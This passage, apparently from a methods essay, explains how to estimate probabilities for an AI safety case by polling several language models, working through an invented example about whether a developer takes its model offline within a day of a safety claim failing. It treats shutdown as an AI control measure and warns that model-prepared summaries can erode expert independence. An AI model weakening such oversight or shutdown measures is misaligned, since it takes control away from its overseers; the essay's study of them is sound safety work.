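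The design also lets the facilitator give the experts material that the AI has prepared. In a safety case, this could remove the independence that people were meant to bring, because an engineer who reads a model's summary before answering may overlook what it leaves out. People should answer first, from their own knowledge and the original documents, and see the models' answers in the second round.

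A person can be useful without being more accurate than the models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) set out to test this possibility. Suppose a panel of fifty calls to one model is typically 12 points from the truth, and an engineer is typically 15 points away. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their two answers is typically 9.6 points away. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically 11.7 points away, so the engineer adds very little.

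Adding the engineer as one of 51 equal panellists would reduce the error only from 12 to 11.8 points, even if the engineer's errors were unrelated to the model's. The organiser would do better to average the fifty calls into one answer before combining it with the engineer's.

### A worked example for one leaf

Suppose an organiser wants the probability that the developer takes its model offline within a day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. The organiser words the question three ways and asks each of four base models each version five times, making 60 separate calls, all with the same evidence. The figures that follow are invented.

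In wording 1, the organiser asks for the probability that the model goes offline within a day. In wording 2, the organiser asks for the probability that it is still running after a day, and subtracts the answer from 100%. In wording 3, the organiser asks in how many of 100 such emergencies the model would go offline in time. Asking in both directions helps to cancel any tendency to agree with what a question proposes, and varying the wording can expose a misreading like the one that affected the ransom question. The table shows the average of the five repeats.

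| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Model B | 84% | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| Model C | 76% | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Model D | 80% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Average | 82% | 74% | 78% | 78% |

The organiser then separates the sources of variation:

- **Repetition.** Within each of the 12 cells, the organiser calculates the variance of the five repeats. Suppose these average 16, for a standard deviation of 4.0 points.
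- **Leftover variation.** If models and wordings had separate effects that simply added up, each cell would equal its row average plus its column average minus 78. The squared differences from this pattern add up to 24. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives 4. Averaging five repeats leaves a variance of 16/5 = 3.2, so nearly all of this is repetition noise.
- **Model.** The variance of the four row averages is 34.7. Each row averages three cells, so 4/3 of this is leftover variation. Subtracting it gives 33.3, or a standard deviation of 5.8 points.
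- **Wording.** The variance of the three column averages is 16. Each column averages four cells, so the organiser subtracts 4/4 and gets 15, or 3.9 points.

Models account for about half of the variation, and wording and repetition for about a quarter each. More repeats would therefore waste money. The usual standard error from 60 answers would be about 0.9 points, but the four models and three wordings alone leave an uncertainty of √(33.3/4 + 15/3), or about 3.7 points. Neither figure includes errors that all the models share.

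To estimate those, the organiser puts 40 seed questions through exactly the same procedure. Each seed asks for a percentage from past records, such as the share of 200 unannounced drills that finished within a day. Averaging over wordings and repeats gives one answer per model for each seed, and subtracting the true percentage gives its error. Suppose the models are on average 6 points too high. After the organiser subtracts each model's own average error, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the six pairs of models have an average error correlation of 0.6. The effective panel size is then

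4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 1.4

Forty seed questions give only a rough estimate of this number. For a single pair of models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.36 to 0.77, which would put the effective panel size between 1.9 and 1.2. The estimate is even less certain if the seed questions are related to each other.

On the seeds, the four-model average has a remaining error of 12 × √(0.6 + 0.4/4), or about 10 points. The shared part alone is 12 × √0.6, or 9.3 points. If the organiser thinks the seeds are similar enough to the leaf, they can reasonably subtract the 6-point lean and report 72%. If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% range extends about 17 points either side, allowing for some uncertainty about the lean. The shared error alone would require about 15 points either side, so the organiser should not report a narrower range, however closely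 the 60 answers agree.

| What to report | Value |
|---|---|
| First-round average, uncorrected | 78% |
| Averages of the four models | 84%, 82%, 72%, 74% |
| Standard deviation due to model, wording and repetition | 5.8, 3.9 and 4.0 points |
| Average error on 40 seeds | 6 points too high |
| Error correlation and effective panel size | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Corrected estimate | 72% |
| 90% range | 55% to 89% |

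An organiser who also runs a second round should report its result on a separate line and still base the range on the seed questions. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, likewise consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. The organiser also needs to test second-round estimates separately on the seed questions, because feedback may have changed the panel's errors as well as its answers.

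In this example, the decision about the safety case is easy because the leaf needs about 99.3% and even the top of the range is 10 points short. The developer would learn more from an unannounced shutdown drill with paying customers connected than from another sixty calls.
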